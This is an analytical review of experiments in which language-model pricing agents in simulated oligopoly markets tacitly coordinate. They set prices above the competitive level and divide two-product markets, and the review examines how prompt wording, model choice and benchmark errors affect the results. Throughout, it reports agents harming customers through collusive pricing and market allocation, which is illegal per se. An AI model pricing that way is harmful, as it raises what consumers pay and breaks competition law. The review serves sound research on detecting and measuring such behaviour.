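# How prompt wording affects tacit coordination among language-model pricing agents

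## What do simulated pricing games measure?

A pricing agent is a language model that sets a price, or a production quantity, for one firm in each round of a simulated market. Researchers give two or more agents written instructions (the prompt) and have them compete in the same market over many rounds. The agents cannot message each other, but their prices often settle well above the competitive level. In markets with several products, the firms sometimes end up dividing the products between them, each supplying a different one. How much the agents coordinate depends partly on the wording of the prompt, including phrases that look harmless to a human reader.

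Experimenters can call a price "too high" only in a market where they know the competitive price. They take such markets from oligopoly theory, the branch of economics that studies markets with few sellers.

### Repeated competition between a few firms

In a repeated game, the players face the same decision every round and can see what happened in earlier rounds. Here, the players are firms that decide either what price to charge or how much to produce. When firms set prices (Bertrand competition), customers then decide how much each firm sells. When firms set quantities (Cournot competition), the market price falls as total output rises. A firm competes aggressively by cutting its price in the first case and by producing more in the second.

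Both versions have the same two benchmarks. The Nash price is the price at which no firm would gain by changing only its own price in a game played once. The joint-monopoly price is the price a single owner of all the firms would choose. Any price above the Nash price is supracompetitive. If customers see the products as somewhat different, the Nash price is above cost, so each firm keeps a margin even under competition.

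A simple game in which two firms choose quantities has the same structure. Suppose the market price is 13 minus total output and each unit costs 1 to make. At the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 4 units, the price is 5, and each earns 16. A single owner of both firms would have each produce 3, raising the price to 7 and each firm's profit to 18. But if one firm produces 3, the other can earn 20.25 by producing 4.5, which reduces the first firm's profit to 13.5.

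Firms can escape this temptation by explicit agreement, as members of a cartel do when they meet and fix prices. They can also reach the same outcome tacitly, without an agreement or any messages, if each firm observes the others' market behaviour and keeps its price up as long as they do. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) points out that antitrust policy typically targets only explicit agreements. Any coordination among pricing agents that cannot communicate is tacit.

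### What an agent has to go on

The design that later studies copy or adapt comes from Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. One complete simulated market, a run, lasts 300 rounds. In every round each agent receives a text with these parts:

- an opening passage that states its task and its goal, such as maximizing profit in the long run (this is the part that the experimenters vary);
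- the firm's cost per unit, with some text meant to deter absurdly high prices;
- the market history of the last 100 rounds, which gives all firms' prices and the agent's own sales and profit;
- the "plans and insights" that the agent wrote down in the previous round;
- a request to explain its reasoning, write new plans and insights, and name a price.

Each call to a language model is a separate computation, and nothing carries over from one call to the next unless the experimenters include it in the prompt. If an agent decides in round 40 to test a lower price for ten rounds, it can follow that plan in later rounds only if the plan is in its notes.

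The prompt omits the formula that turns prices into sales, so the agent has to work out from the history how customers respond. It also omits the fact that the competitor is a computer program. Fish and colleagues multiplied all money amounts by 1, 3.2 or 10, depending on the run, because a language model might treat a price of 1.50 differently from a price of 15. They divided the factor out before reporting results.

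Prices within a run depend on one another because every agent reads the earlier prices before setting the next. A 300-round run is therefore statistically one independent observation of how a market developed. When Fish and colleagues compare prices between prompts, they average over the last 50 rounds and use only one firm from each run.

### A market in numbers

Most of the pricing studies use the same demand model, called logit. It treats each customer as choosing between the firms' products and buying nothing. With two firms, a quality of 2 for both products, a differentiation parameter of 0.25, an outside option of 0 and a scale of 100, firm 1 sells

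q₁ = 100 · e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ]

units at prices p₁ and p₂. The 1 in the denominator stands for buying nothing. A smaller differentiation parameter would make the products closer substitutes and customers quicker to switch. Each unit costs 1, so firm 1 earns (p₁ − 1) · q₁.

Both benchmark prices come from using calculus to maximize profit. If s is a firm's share of all potential customers, a firm that considers only its own profit does best when its margin, p − 1, equals 0.25/(1 − s). With two identical firms, this gives a price of about 1.473. A single owner of both products gains nothing when one takes customers from the other, so the best margin rises to 0.25 divided by the share of potential customers who buy nothing, and the price rises to about 1.925. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, reports the same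 two values for his version of the market.

| Firm A's price | Firm B's price | A sells | B sells | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 1.473 | 47.1 | 47.1 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| 1.925 | 1.925 | 36.5 | 36.5 | 33.75 | 33.75 |
| 1.66 | 1.925 | 62.4 | 21.6 | 41.2 | 20.0 |

Moving from the Nash price to the joint-monopoly price raises each firm's profit by half. Customers who still buy pay more, and the share who buy nothing rises from about 6% to about 27%.

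The last row shows why the firms have trouble keeping prices high. If B stays at 1.925, A's best reply is to cut to roughly 1.66, which raises its profit from 33.75 to 41.2 and leaves B with 20. B then does best by cutting to about 1.55, which raises its own profit to 30.4 and lowers A's to 23.7. If each firm keeps choosing its best reply for the current round, the next prices are about 1.51 and 1.49, and they end at 1.473. Two firms that care only about the current round therefore cannot stay at 1.925, even though both prefer it to 1.473. When two agents do stay near 1.925 for dozens of rounds, something must explain why they don't cut their prices.

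### Reward and punishment

In the standard account, firms keep prices high because each expects its rival to punish a price cut. A firm that undercuts gains at first, but its rival responds with low prices, and the loss from the price war outweighs the gain. If the firm keeps its price high, its rival does too. In the simplest version, the grim trigger, both firms charge the joint-monopoly price until one undercuts, then return to the Nash price forever. In more refined schemes, firms punish for a limited time and then restore the high price. Any such scheme works only if departures from the agreed path trigger the punishment, the punishment makes them unprofitable, and the punishing firm has reason to carry it out.

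In the logit market, whether a firm gains by holding the high price depends on how patient it is. Let a unit of profit in the next round be worth δ times a unit now. Holding the high price forever is worth 33.75/(1 − δ), while cutting once and then facing a grim trigger is worth 41.2 + 22.3 · δ/(1 − δ). Holding is worth more whenever δ exceeds about 0.39, which agrees with the threshold of about 40 percent that Calvano and colleagues give for this market. At the δ of 0.95 that they use in their simulations, holding is worth about 675 and cutting about 465. This argument fails if both firms know which round is the last. Neither then has anything to lose by cutting in that round, so the threat of punishment there can't deter a cut in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

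Prices can also be high without any threat of punishment. A seller that has never tried a lower price may not have learned that doing so would be more profitable. Calvano and colleagues describe a 2008 study in which Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak had learning programs choose how much to produce rather than what price to charge. The programs produced less than the Nash quantity, as colluding firms would. But programs that had no memory and gave no weight to future profits produced even less. These programs could neither punish nor be deterred, so their low output looks like a failure to learn the best strategy.

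Researchers use the word "collusion" in different senses. Calvano and colleagues require evidence of a reward-and-punishment scheme and do not treat high prices alone as proof. Fish and colleagues define collusion more broadly, to include supracompetitive outcomes that learning algorithms produce without humans designing them to do so. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), written with regulators in mind, also distinguishes collusion from high prices in general, limiting the term to cases in which the behaviour of several firms jointly sustains the high price. The price level in a simulation shows whether customers pay more, but finding out why takes further tests, such as forcing one firm to cut its price and observing how the others respond.

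### Two versions of the collusion index

To compare markets with different costs and currencies, researchers convert outcomes into a score that is 0 at the Nash benchmark and 1 at the joint-monopoly benchmark. Some compute it from prices:

(average price − Nash price) / (joint-monopoly price − Nash price)

Others put profits in place of prices:

(average profit − Nash profit) / (joint-monopoly profit − Nash profit)

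Calvano and colleagues use the profit version and call it the average profit gain. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) uses the price version for the same market. Both versions go by names like "collusion index", so readers comparing scores across papers can easily mistake one for the other.

For example, Fish and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in the logit market in February 2026 and report an average price of 1.79 and an average profit of 27.19 per firm. The price version of the measure is (1.79 − 1.473)/(1.925 − 1.473), or about 0.7, and the profit version is (27.19 − 22.29)/(33.75 − 22.29), or about 0.4. The same runs are therefore most of the way to monopoly by price but less than halfway there by profit.

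The gap arises because prices varied. If both firms had charged 1.79 in every round, each would have earned 32.5, and the profit score would have been 0.89, higher than the price score. If one had charged 1.66 and the other 1.925, the average price would still have been 1.79, but the average profit would have been 30.6 and the profit score 0.72. Actual profits were even lower, so prices must have differed considerably between firms, runs or rounds, and some were probably above the joint-monopoly level.

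The gap between the price and profit scores grows fastest when firms overprice. Two firms that both charge 2.50 earn 16 each, which is less than they would earn at the Nash price, so they score below zero by profit but about 2.3 by price. Such extremes affect medians less. The medians for GPT-5.2 (1.72 for price, 29.19 for profit) give scores of 0.55 by price and 0.60 by profit, so the profit score is now the higher of the two.

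The price score more closely reflects what customers lose, and the profit score better shows whether the firms gained from high prices, so neither is the single correct measure. Two agents that price above the joint-monopoly level are coordinating badly even if the goal is joint profit, because they earn less together than they would at that level. A high price score with a low profit score is a reason to check the individual runs before calling the outcome collusive.

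### The precedent: Q-learning

The logit market and its parameters come from work on Q-learning programs, an older kind of program that learns by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with an estimated long-run value for every price in every situation. It usually picks the price with the highest value, sometimes picks at random, and corrects one entry after each round. Calvano and colleagues gave each program 15 possible prices and a memory of both firms' last prices, so its table covered 225 situations and had 3,375 entries. Nobody instructed the programs to cooperate, but across the learning settings the team tried, average profits ended up 70 to 90 percent of the way from the Nash level to the monopoly level. When the team forced one program to undercut for a single round, its rival cut its own price in the next round. Both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven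 rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. The team interpreted this pattern as learned punishment, and therefore as genuine tacit collusion.

The high prices have been reproduced, but there is less support for the idea that the programs learned to deter undercutting. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs in the same market and found an average price score of 0.67, which corresponds to a price of about 1.775. Two firms charging that price would score 0.86 by profit, which matches the 85 percent profit gain in the main setting of the 2020 study. They also reproduced the price war after a forced cut, but a forced price increase set off the same war, which would be odd if the programs were following a rule to deter undercutting. The earlier test had forced a single cut and then returned control to the program. Lopes de Moraes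 and De Losso instead froze each program and calculated the best possible plan against it, which raised profits by 17.5 percent on average. In five pairs that they retrained under the original stopping rule, the gain was 10.4 percent. On this evidence, the programs kept prices high largely because they stopped experimenting before they found profitable deviations.

*Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves a compatible result. Under some conditions, Q-learning firms keep prices high with strategies that never punish, and under others they use a grim trigger. None of these results necessarily applies to language models, which do not learn by filling in a table.

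The Q-learning programs learned too slowly for the result to carry over easily to real markets. With mid-range settings they took 850,000 rounds on average to converge, which would be several years even at a few minutes per round. They could train in a simulation first, but what they learned with one partner helped little at first with another. When Calvano and colleagues re-paired trained programs, the profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 percent before the programs adapted. Fish and colleagues argue that language models remove this obstacle because their developers have already trained them on large bodies of text, and a firm can use one in a market the model has never encountered. Their agents reached supracompetitive prices within runs of 300 rounds.

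The change also let experimenters ask whether the wording of a goal affects pricing. Two firms with the same goal can word it differently when they instruct a language model, whereas a Q-learning program receives its goal as a number, the profit from the last round.

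## Do efficiency-oriented prompts make agents divide a market sooner?

Pricing agents can divide a market tacitly, with each supplying one product and leaving the other to its rival. One small experiment suggests that they do this sooner with a prompt about efficiency than with a prompt about beating the rival. When firms agree to divide a market by product, region or type of customer, lawyers call it market allocation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) calls such an agreement a "classic example" of conduct that is illegal per se in the United States, which means that a court does not ask whether the particular agreement did harm.

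### Two firms and two products

Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, tested whether language models divide a Cournot market. In each round, two firms decide how many units of products A and B to make. Each product's price is 100 minus half the two firms' combined output of it. In the main setting, one firm can make A for 40 a unit and B for 50, while the other can make A for 50 and B for 40. Neither can make more than 100 units a round. Both firms use the same language model. Each run lasts 50 rounds, but the agents do not know this number.

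The researchers based their prompt on Fish and colleagues' prompt, including the notes that an agent carries from round to round. They told each agent that its top priority was the user's total long-run profit, and that it should explore many ways of allocating production and "lock in" on one only when confident that no other earned more. They did not mention efficiency or beating the rival.

Competition alone produces some specialisation in this market. At the Nash equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of the product in which it has the lower cost and 27 of the other. Both products sell at 63.3, and each firm earns 1,444 a round. If each firm stopped making its costlier product and acted as a monopolist in the other, it would make 60 units, sell them at 70 and earn 1,800 a round. Specialisation is therefore evidence of coordination only if it exceeds the level at the Nash equilibrium.

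Lin and colleagues first measured specialisation with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of a firm's two quantities divided by their mean. This coefficient is 0 for a firm that makes equal amounts of both products and 1 for a firm that makes only one. With the costs above, it is already 0.27 at the Nash equilibrium.

### Specialisation and high prices can come apart

The 2024 version of the paper covers OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. When costs were unequal, the agents soon specialised almost completely. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues later rebuilt the market with newer models in *Institutional AI* (2026). They report that the low-cost firm effectively monopolised its product in all ten runs.

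The agents also tended to produce more than a monopolist would. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe frequent allocations of roughly 80 units of one product and 5 of the other, where a monopolist would make 60 and 0. If both firms did this with opposite products, 85 units of each product would sell at a price of 57.5. The market would be almost completely divided, but customers would pay less than under ordinary competition (the Nash equilibrium), and each firm would earn about 1,437, slightly less than at that equilibrium.

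The reverse happened in a run where every unit cost 50. Neither firm specialised much, but the quantities settled closer to the joint-monopoly level than to the Nash level. This also harms customers, because the firms hold back output of both products. A specialisation score alone can therefore suggest harm in a market where there is none and miss it in another.

Lin and colleagues addressed this problem in a May 2025 revision of the paper by measuring division and harm separately. They now measured division with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the firms' squared market shares, which with two firms runs from 0.5 for an equal split to 1 for a monopoly. They measured harm with consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, as a fraction of its value at the Nash equilibrium.

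Lin and colleagues also tested six newer models: OpenAI's o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In one run with GPT-4.1, each firm ended up as the only seller of one product, and consumer surplus fell to about 73 percent of the Nash level. If both products sold equally, that means about 62 units of each at a price near 69, almost exactly what two monopolists would choose. They write that many of the six models divided the market, but only a few limited production at the customers' expense.

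The GPT-4.1 experiments included five runs at each of three temperatures, which control how random the model's output is, both with unequal costs and with all costs at 50. Division and consumer surplus differed significantly from their Nash values. The test resamples blocks of rounds within a run, so it can show that a run's average differs from the Nash value, but it gives little information about how much runs differ from each other.

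Lin and colleagues also changed the wording of their claim. In 2024 they wrote that their agents "collude"; in the corresponding sentence of 2025, they wrote that the agents "display cooperative behavior" and divide up the market. They still kept "collusion" in the title and describe the GPT-4.1 run as "textbook collusion". In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) avoid the term "algorithmic collusion" altogether because of what "collusion" means in competition law.

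One observation by Lin and colleagues suggests more than specialisation. In their 2025 runs, an agent that had left a product never returned to it, even though returning would have raised its short-term profit. With costs of 40 and 50, a firm could add about 200 to its profit of 1,800 by making 20 units of its rival's product for one round. Lin and colleagues infer that the agents expected retaliation, but they report no run in which they forced a firm to return and observed its rival's response. They had also told the agents to lock in once confident, and an agent that stopped experimenting early would stay out for that reason alone. The Q-learning programs described above kept prices high in much the same way, by settling before they had found the profitable deviation.

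Agents do not always divide a two-product market. In a side experiment in the 2024 version, two GPT-4o agents set prices instead of quantities and could spend their profits on lowering the cost of either product. The agents had wrongly assumed that they must sell both products, so Lin and colleagues added a line in capital letters saying they need not, and advised an agent that was losing in one product to consider the other. Even so, only two of the ten runs ended with each firm in its own product. In seven, one firm took over both products, and in the remaining run the two firms charged the same high price for both.

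### Two prompts, ten rounds

Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, varied the wording. The authors, two software engineers, published the experiment in December 2025 as an article on the website Tech Policy Press. They used Google's Gemini for both firms in a Cournot-style market with two products. Each agent chose quantities for both products and saw past prices and quantities, but not its competitor's profit or strategy. The agents played ten rounds with a competitive prompt and ten with a prompt that Jain and Kiran call neutral, which is the efficiency-oriented prompt. They list five differences:

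| Part of the prompt | Competitive prompt | Efficiency-oriented prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Role | "a company operating in a competitive market" | "a company operating in a market" |
| Goal | maximize profit "by outperforming your competitor, Firm B" | maximize profit "through efficient decision-making" |
| Strategy | "Dominate the market" through strategic choices of output | "Optimize production quantities" for the best results |
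| Approach | "Use aggressive tactics and competitive strategies" | "Use strategic planning and operational efficiency" |
| Market | keep ahead of Firm B and "capture market share" | balance supply with demand and stay profitable |

With the efficiency-oriented prompt, the firms split the market completely after two rounds, with one firm dominating each product. With the competitive prompt, their quantities fluctuated, and they had specialised only partly by round five. Jain and Kiran conclude that neutral wording can speed up collusion. They suggest that competitive language gives an agent more tactics to weigh, while efficiency language makes the split look obvious. They want firms to disclose the prompts they use for pricing.

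Jain and Kiran point out that both pairs of agents moved toward dividing the market. The competitive prompt did not prevent this, at least within ten rounds, but the pairs differed in how quickly and how completely they did so.

It is hard to say which words made the difference, because so many changed at once. Besides the five pairs in the table, Jain and Kiran quote "undercut competitor" and "attack strategies" from the competitive prompt. Some of the changes also alter the agent's goal. Being told to capture market share gives an agent a reason to keep selling both products, whatever it thinks its rival intends, and the other prompt gives no such reason. The slower split may therefore show only that the agent was following its instructions.

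Jain and Kiran also did not include a plain prompt with profit as the only goal. Without one, the gap between two rounds and five could have arisen because the wording about efficiency sped up the division or because the wording about dominating the market slowed it down. In Lin and colleagues' runs, agents reached near-complete specialisation with a prompt that contained neither kind of wording. But those runs used different models and probably a different market, so they can't serve as the baseline for Jain and Kiran's results.

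The article doesn't report the number of repetitions or a statistical test. If Jain and Kiran ran each prompt once, the result is weak evidence about wording, because language models answer with some randomness. Even if the prompts made no difference and ties were impossible, the efficiency-oriented prompt would come out faster half the time. Repeating the experiment a few times would have been much more informative. With five runs of each prompt, the probability that all five efficiency-oriented runs would be faster than all five competitive ones by chance is 1 in 252.

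The article also does not measure welfare, such as consumer surplus. The complete split might have come with high prices, as in the GPT-4.1 run above, or with over-production and low prices.

### When a split needs coordination

Suppose two firms can each make two products. Every unit costs 10 to make, and each product sells at 100 minus the total quantity of it supplied. If a rival makes r units of a product, a firm earns the most from that product by making (90 − r)/2 units. When both firms follow this rule, each makes 30 units of each product. The price is then 40, so a firm earns (40 − 10) · 30 = 900 per product, or 1,800 in all.

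If each firm instead takes one product for itself, it faces no rival output, and the rule gives 45 units. These sell at 55 for a profit of 45 · 45 = 2,025, so each firm gains 225. Consumer surplus per product, which is half the square of the quantity sold, falls from 1,800 to 1,012.5.

The split is unstable if firms care only about the current round. A firm that keeps making its own product and also enters its rival's market does best by making 22.5 units of the rival's product. The price of that product drops to 32.5, and the entrant earns an extra 506.25, for a total of about 2,531. The rival's profit halves to 1,012.5.

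If each firm expects its rival to respond to entry with a grim trigger, it does better to stay out when δ, the weight it gives to next-round profit, exceeds about 0.69. The threshold for holding the joint-monopoly price in the previous section's pricing market was only 0.39, so on these numbers a split takes more patience to sustain than a high price.

The split no longer requires coordination if each firm has one product that is expensive for it to make. Suppose each firm's cost stays at 10 a unit for its stronger product but rises to 70 for its weaker one. The rival, as the only seller of that weaker product, sells 45 units at 55. A firm that pays 70 a unit can't profit at that price, and its own output would lower the price further. Each firm therefore stays out of its weaker product even in a game played once, so the split is now the Nash outcome. Quantities, prices, profits and consumer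 surplus are the same as in the coordinated split, so nobody could tell the two cases apart from market data without knowing the costs.

Between these extremes, the Nash outcome moves gradually from equal production to a complete split:

| Unit cost of the weaker product | Nash output, stronger product | Nash output, weaker product | One-round gain from entering the rival's product after a split |
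|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 30 | 506 |
| 25 | 35 | 20 | 225 |
| 40 | 40 | 10 | 56 |
| 55 or more | 45 | 0 | 0 |

The turning point is 55 because that is the price a monopolist charges. Once a firm's cost reaches the price its rival would charge alone, the two firms have nothing left to coordinate.

### Which case do the two experiments resemble?

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes Lin and colleagues' finding as each firm withdrawing from the product in which the other has the cost advantage. The published costs show that this is only partly the ordinary specialisation that the description could suggest.

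The market of Lin and colleagues, with costs of 40 and 50, corresponds to the second row of the table. At the Nash equilibrium, the low-cost firm supplies 64 percent of its product. After a complete split, a firm that enters its rival's product raises its own profit by 11 percent for one round. A complete split would be the Nash outcome only if the weaker product cost 70 or more, because a monopolist with a cost of 40 would charge 70. The cost difference therefore explains why each firm leans toward a particular product, and perhaps why the agents found the split so quickly, but not why they left the other product entirely.

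Lin and colleagues also ran two GPT-4.1 agents with a smaller cost gap (49 and 50), and report that they colluded in the same way. At those costs, the Nash quantities are about 35 and 33 units, so competing firms would hardly specialise. This is the paper's best evidence that agents can divide a market beyond what costs imply, though it is a single run.

A larger set of runs supports the same conclusion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran their version of the market 90 times with a plain instruction to maximise long-run profit, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, alone or in pairs. Market concentration (the sum of squared shares) averaged 49 percent above its Nash value. If all runs used the costs in the team's prompt template, again 40 and 50, a complete split would have raised concentration to 86 percent above that value, so the average market was a little more than halfway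 from the Nash outcome to full division.

The team rates half of these runs as severe collusion, but its scale is based only on specialisation and concentration. Two firms that each made 80 units of one product and 5 of the other in Lin and colleagues' market would receive the same rating, even though they would be selling below the Nash price. The runs are therefore good evidence that agents often divide a market when the prompt doesn't mention efficiency, but weaker evidence that customers pay more as a result.

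Jain and Kiran do not publish their firms' costs or the formula that turns quantities into prices, so nobody can place their market in the table. If both firms had the same costs for both products, the complete split after two rounds went beyond the Nash outcome, and the efficiency-oriented prompt was associated with faster coordination. If each firm had one product that it could make only at a much higher cost, competing firms would have chosen the same split anyway. In that case, the agents with the efficiency-oriented prompt found the competitive outcome sooner, and the agents with the competitive prompt were slower to stop making a product that lost them money. Running both prompts several times with equal costs, and again with each firm's weaker product too expensive to sell at a profit, would distinguish between these explanations.

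## Does the effect of wording hold for other models and unlike firms?

Fish and colleagues wrote two versions of their pricing prompt that differ only in the last few lines of the opening passage. Both tell the agent to maximize long-run profit. The profit prompt (P1) repeats that goal and warns against undermining profitability. The undercutting prompt (P2) encourages exploration, mentions risky or aggressive pricing, and notes that undercutting the rival usually increases sales. In 21 runs with each prompt, agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices above the Nash level, and their prices were significantly higher with P1 than with P2.

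Fish and colleagues' follow-up shows that GPT-5.2 still prices above Nash, but not whether it responds less to wording than GPT-4 did. In the test mentioned earlier, the average price was 1.79, well above the Nash price of 1.473, but all 21 runs, at the model's "high" reasoning setting, used P1. Without runs using P2, we can't tell whether P2 would also have led to 1.79, in which case wording would no longer matter for this model, or to 1.473, in which case wording would decide whether customers pay more than the Nash price at all.

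The studies below do compare wordings, or firms that differ from each other. All their models date from 2025 or earlier.

### The same two prompts in other models

In 2026, Garra repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-V3.1 before testing ways to prevent high prices. He changed only the model, keeping the prompts, the 100-round history, the agents' notes and the 21 runs per prompt. He chose DeepSeek-V3.1 because GPT-4 was too expensive and because the model passed a screening test that Fish and colleagues also use, in which an agent without a rival has to find a profitable price. The older DeepSeek-V3 failed that test.

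P1 again led to higher prices than P2 (p = 0.00006) and higher profits (p = 0.00005), with each run counted as one observation. Prices were lower than with GPT-4. With P1, 16 of the 21 runs (76 percent) ended above the Nash price and one ended above the joint-monopoly price. With P2, 6 runs (29 percent) ended above the Nash price, none ended above the joint-monopoly price, and the average price was below the Nash price.

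Wording changed how far GPT-4's prices rose above Nash, but with DeepSeek-V3.1 it largely determined whether prices rose above Nash at all. DeepSeek-V3.1 usually competed with P2 and usually priced above Nash with P1, so testing it with only one of these prompts would have been misleading. The GPT-5.2 result comes from P1 alone and may not hold for that model with other prompts.

Garra also found that the two firms in a run tended to end at similar average prices. He takes this as a sign that the agents follow each other's prices. Part of the similarity could come from what both firms share, such as the prompt and the currency factor. Agents can also follow each other without reaching high prices, and many of these runs stayed closer to Nash than to monopoly.

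Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tested P1 and P2 on GPT-4o and on two versions of it that they had trained further. They trained these versions on examples from simple two-player games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The "rational" version learned to choose whatever earns it the most, while the "moral" version learned to weigh its own payoff against what would happen if everyone acted as it does. Pairs of identical agents then played the logit market in three runs of 300 rounds for each prompt.

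| Agent | Prices with P1 | Prices with P2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | highest of the three, approaching monopoly | modestly above Nash |
| Rational version | moderately above Nash | widely spread around Nash |
| Moral version | above Nash, but lowest of the three | below Nash |

All three priced higher with P1. The gap was largest for GPT-4o and smallest for the moral version, which suggests that training on games other than pricing can change how strongly an agent responds to wording. This ranking is tentative because there were only three runs per prompt.

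The moral version's low prices do not follow from its principle. If both firms act alike, they earn the most at the joint-monopoly price, so an agent that considered only the two firms should have priced higher than the rational version. Perhaps the agent also gave weight to customers, or training changed its pricing in a way the principle doesn't explain.

### One added sentence, nine models

P1 and P2 differ in several phrases, but the two prompts in *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) differ by only one sentence. The plain prompt asks the agent to maximize long-run cumulative profit, and the other adds a reminder that a lower price may increase sales by attracting the competitor's customers. Lee and Park tested nine models in the logit market with two firms, and eight of them also with three firms.

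Lee and Park's agents get less information than those of Fish and colleagues. Each agent sees only the latest prices and its own cumulative profit, without a longer history or notes, and the published prompt does not state the cost per unit. Lee and Park use the profit version of the collusion index and average it over the whole run, including the early rounds, when agents are still experimenting.

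In the three-firm market, each model played three runs with each prompt. Adding the sentence lowered GPT-5's average score from 0.384 to 0.157 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.406 to 0.312, but raised Claude Haiku 4.5's from 0.016 to 0.354. None of these differences is statistically significant. Lee and Park report p-values above 0.46 for all three, though their means and standard deviations imply a p-value of about 0.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

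The experiment could have detected only a very large effect of wording on the three models, so these results do not show that wording has no effect. GPT-5's scores with the plain prompt had a standard deviation of 0.45. With three runs per prompt, the averages for the two prompts would have had to differ by about 1.1 to be statistically significant, which is more than the distance from Nash to monopoly.

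Two smaller models, Llama-3.1 8B (p = 0.010) and Qwen-2.5 7B (p = 0.044), did differ at the usual 5 percent level. But with eight comparisons, there is a good chance of finding one such difference by luck. The Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.05/8, or about 0.006, and neither result is below that threshold.

The Llama result is also weak evidence about coordination. Its three-firm scores, −1.083 and −2.062, mean that it sold below cost on average with either prompt, and the added sentence turned a small loss into a large one. Lee and Park describe no screening test like the one Garra used, so some of the smaller models may be unable to price sensibly in this market.

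The two-firm results, in the paper's appendix, need a correction before they can be compared with the others. Lee and Park calculate the scores from a Nash profit of 0.183 and a joint-monopoly profit of 0.316 per firm. Their demand formula and parameters, with a scale of 1 instead of 100, give 0.223 and 0.337. As a result, firms that charge the Nash price score about 0.30 instead of 0, and firms that charge the joint-monopoly price score about 1.16 instead of 1. The highest score in any of their two-firm rounds, 1.161, is close to that joint-monopoly score. The three-firm benchmarks are nearly right.

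The table gives the average scores without and with the added sentence. The middle column recalculates the two-firm scores with the correct benchmarks.

| Model | Two firms, as published | Two firms, recalculated | Three firms, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.042 → 0.913 | 0.86 → 0.71 | 0.406 → 0.312 |
| GPT-5 | 0.660 → 0.462 | 0.42 → 0.19 | 0.384 → 0.157 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.720 → 0.021 | 0.49 → −0.32 | 0.016 → 0.354 |
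| Mistral 7B | 0.283 → 0.079 | −0.02 → −0.26 | 0.176 → 0.016 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 0.248 → −0.844 | −0.06 → −1.33 | −0.522 → −0.574 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.410 → −1.364 | −0.82 → −1.93 | not tested |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.596 → −1.034 | −1.04 → −1.55 | −0.531 → −0.836 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.033 → −1.235 | −1.55 → −1.78 | −0.582 → −0.588 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −1.298 → −3.094 | −1.86 → −3.94 | −1.083 → −2.062 |

With two firms, the score fell for every model. Lee and Park publish no significance tests for these results, but their means and standard deviations allow a rough check, which the error in the benchmarks doesn't affect. GPT-5 and the Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters had five runs per prompt, and the others had three. The p-value is about 0.06 for GPT-5, 0.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only the results for Qwen-2.5 14B and Llama-3.1 8B would remain significant after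 a correction for nine comparisons.

The models together provide stronger evidence than any one of them. If the sentence had no effect on any model, each score would be as likely to rise as to fall, and all nine would fall in only one of 512 experiments on average. With three firms, seven of eight scores fell, and at least seven would fall by chance about 3.5 percent of the time. The sentence therefore probably lowers profits in general, though the data can't show by how much for a particular frontier model.

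For GPT-5, most of the change was in the most profitable rounds. On the recalculated scale, the upper quartile for its two-firm rounds fell from 0.84 with the plain prompt to 0.20 with the added sentence. The median fell from 0.27 to 0.06, so in a typical round with the sentence, the two firms together earned little more than they would have at the Nash price.

With two firms, the choice of model could matter more than whether the prompt included the reminder about lower prices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the reminder scored well above GPT-5 without it (0.71 against 0.42). With three firms, Claude with the reminder scored slightly below GPT-5 without it (0.312 against 0.384).

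The recalculation also weakens Lee and Park's claim that collusion declined for all three frontier models when a third firm joined. Averaged over both prompts, the corrected score falls from 0.79 to 0.36 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it barely changes for GPT-5 (0.30 to 0.27) and rises from 0.08 to 0.19 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

### The same instructions in two languages

Translating a prompt changes its wording but not its instructions. In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, Neves and Bussmann of CADE, Brazil's competition authority, ran pricing agents in English and Portuguese. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Sabiá-3, Maritaca AI's model for Brazilian Portuguese.

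Their market has a simpler demand formula than the logit market. Each firm sells 1,400 units minus 200 times its own price plus 100 times its rival's price, and each unit costs 2. The Nash price is 6, at which each firm earns 3,200. The joint-monopoly price is 8, at which each earns 3,600. If its rival charges 8, a firm maximizes its profit for one round by charging 6.50, which earns it 4,050. Firms therefore have an incentive to undercut, as they do in the logit market.

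Neves and Bussmann report that prices settled above the competitive level even when the agents could not communicate and were not instructed to collude, and that the language influenced the outcome. But something other than wording can cause a difference between languages. A model may reason less well in a language that made up less of its training text, and poor reasoning can raise or lower prices. The choice of models helps test this explanation, because if weak Portuguese were the cause, the two languages should differ less for Sabiá-3 than for Gemini.

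### Firms with different instructions or different models

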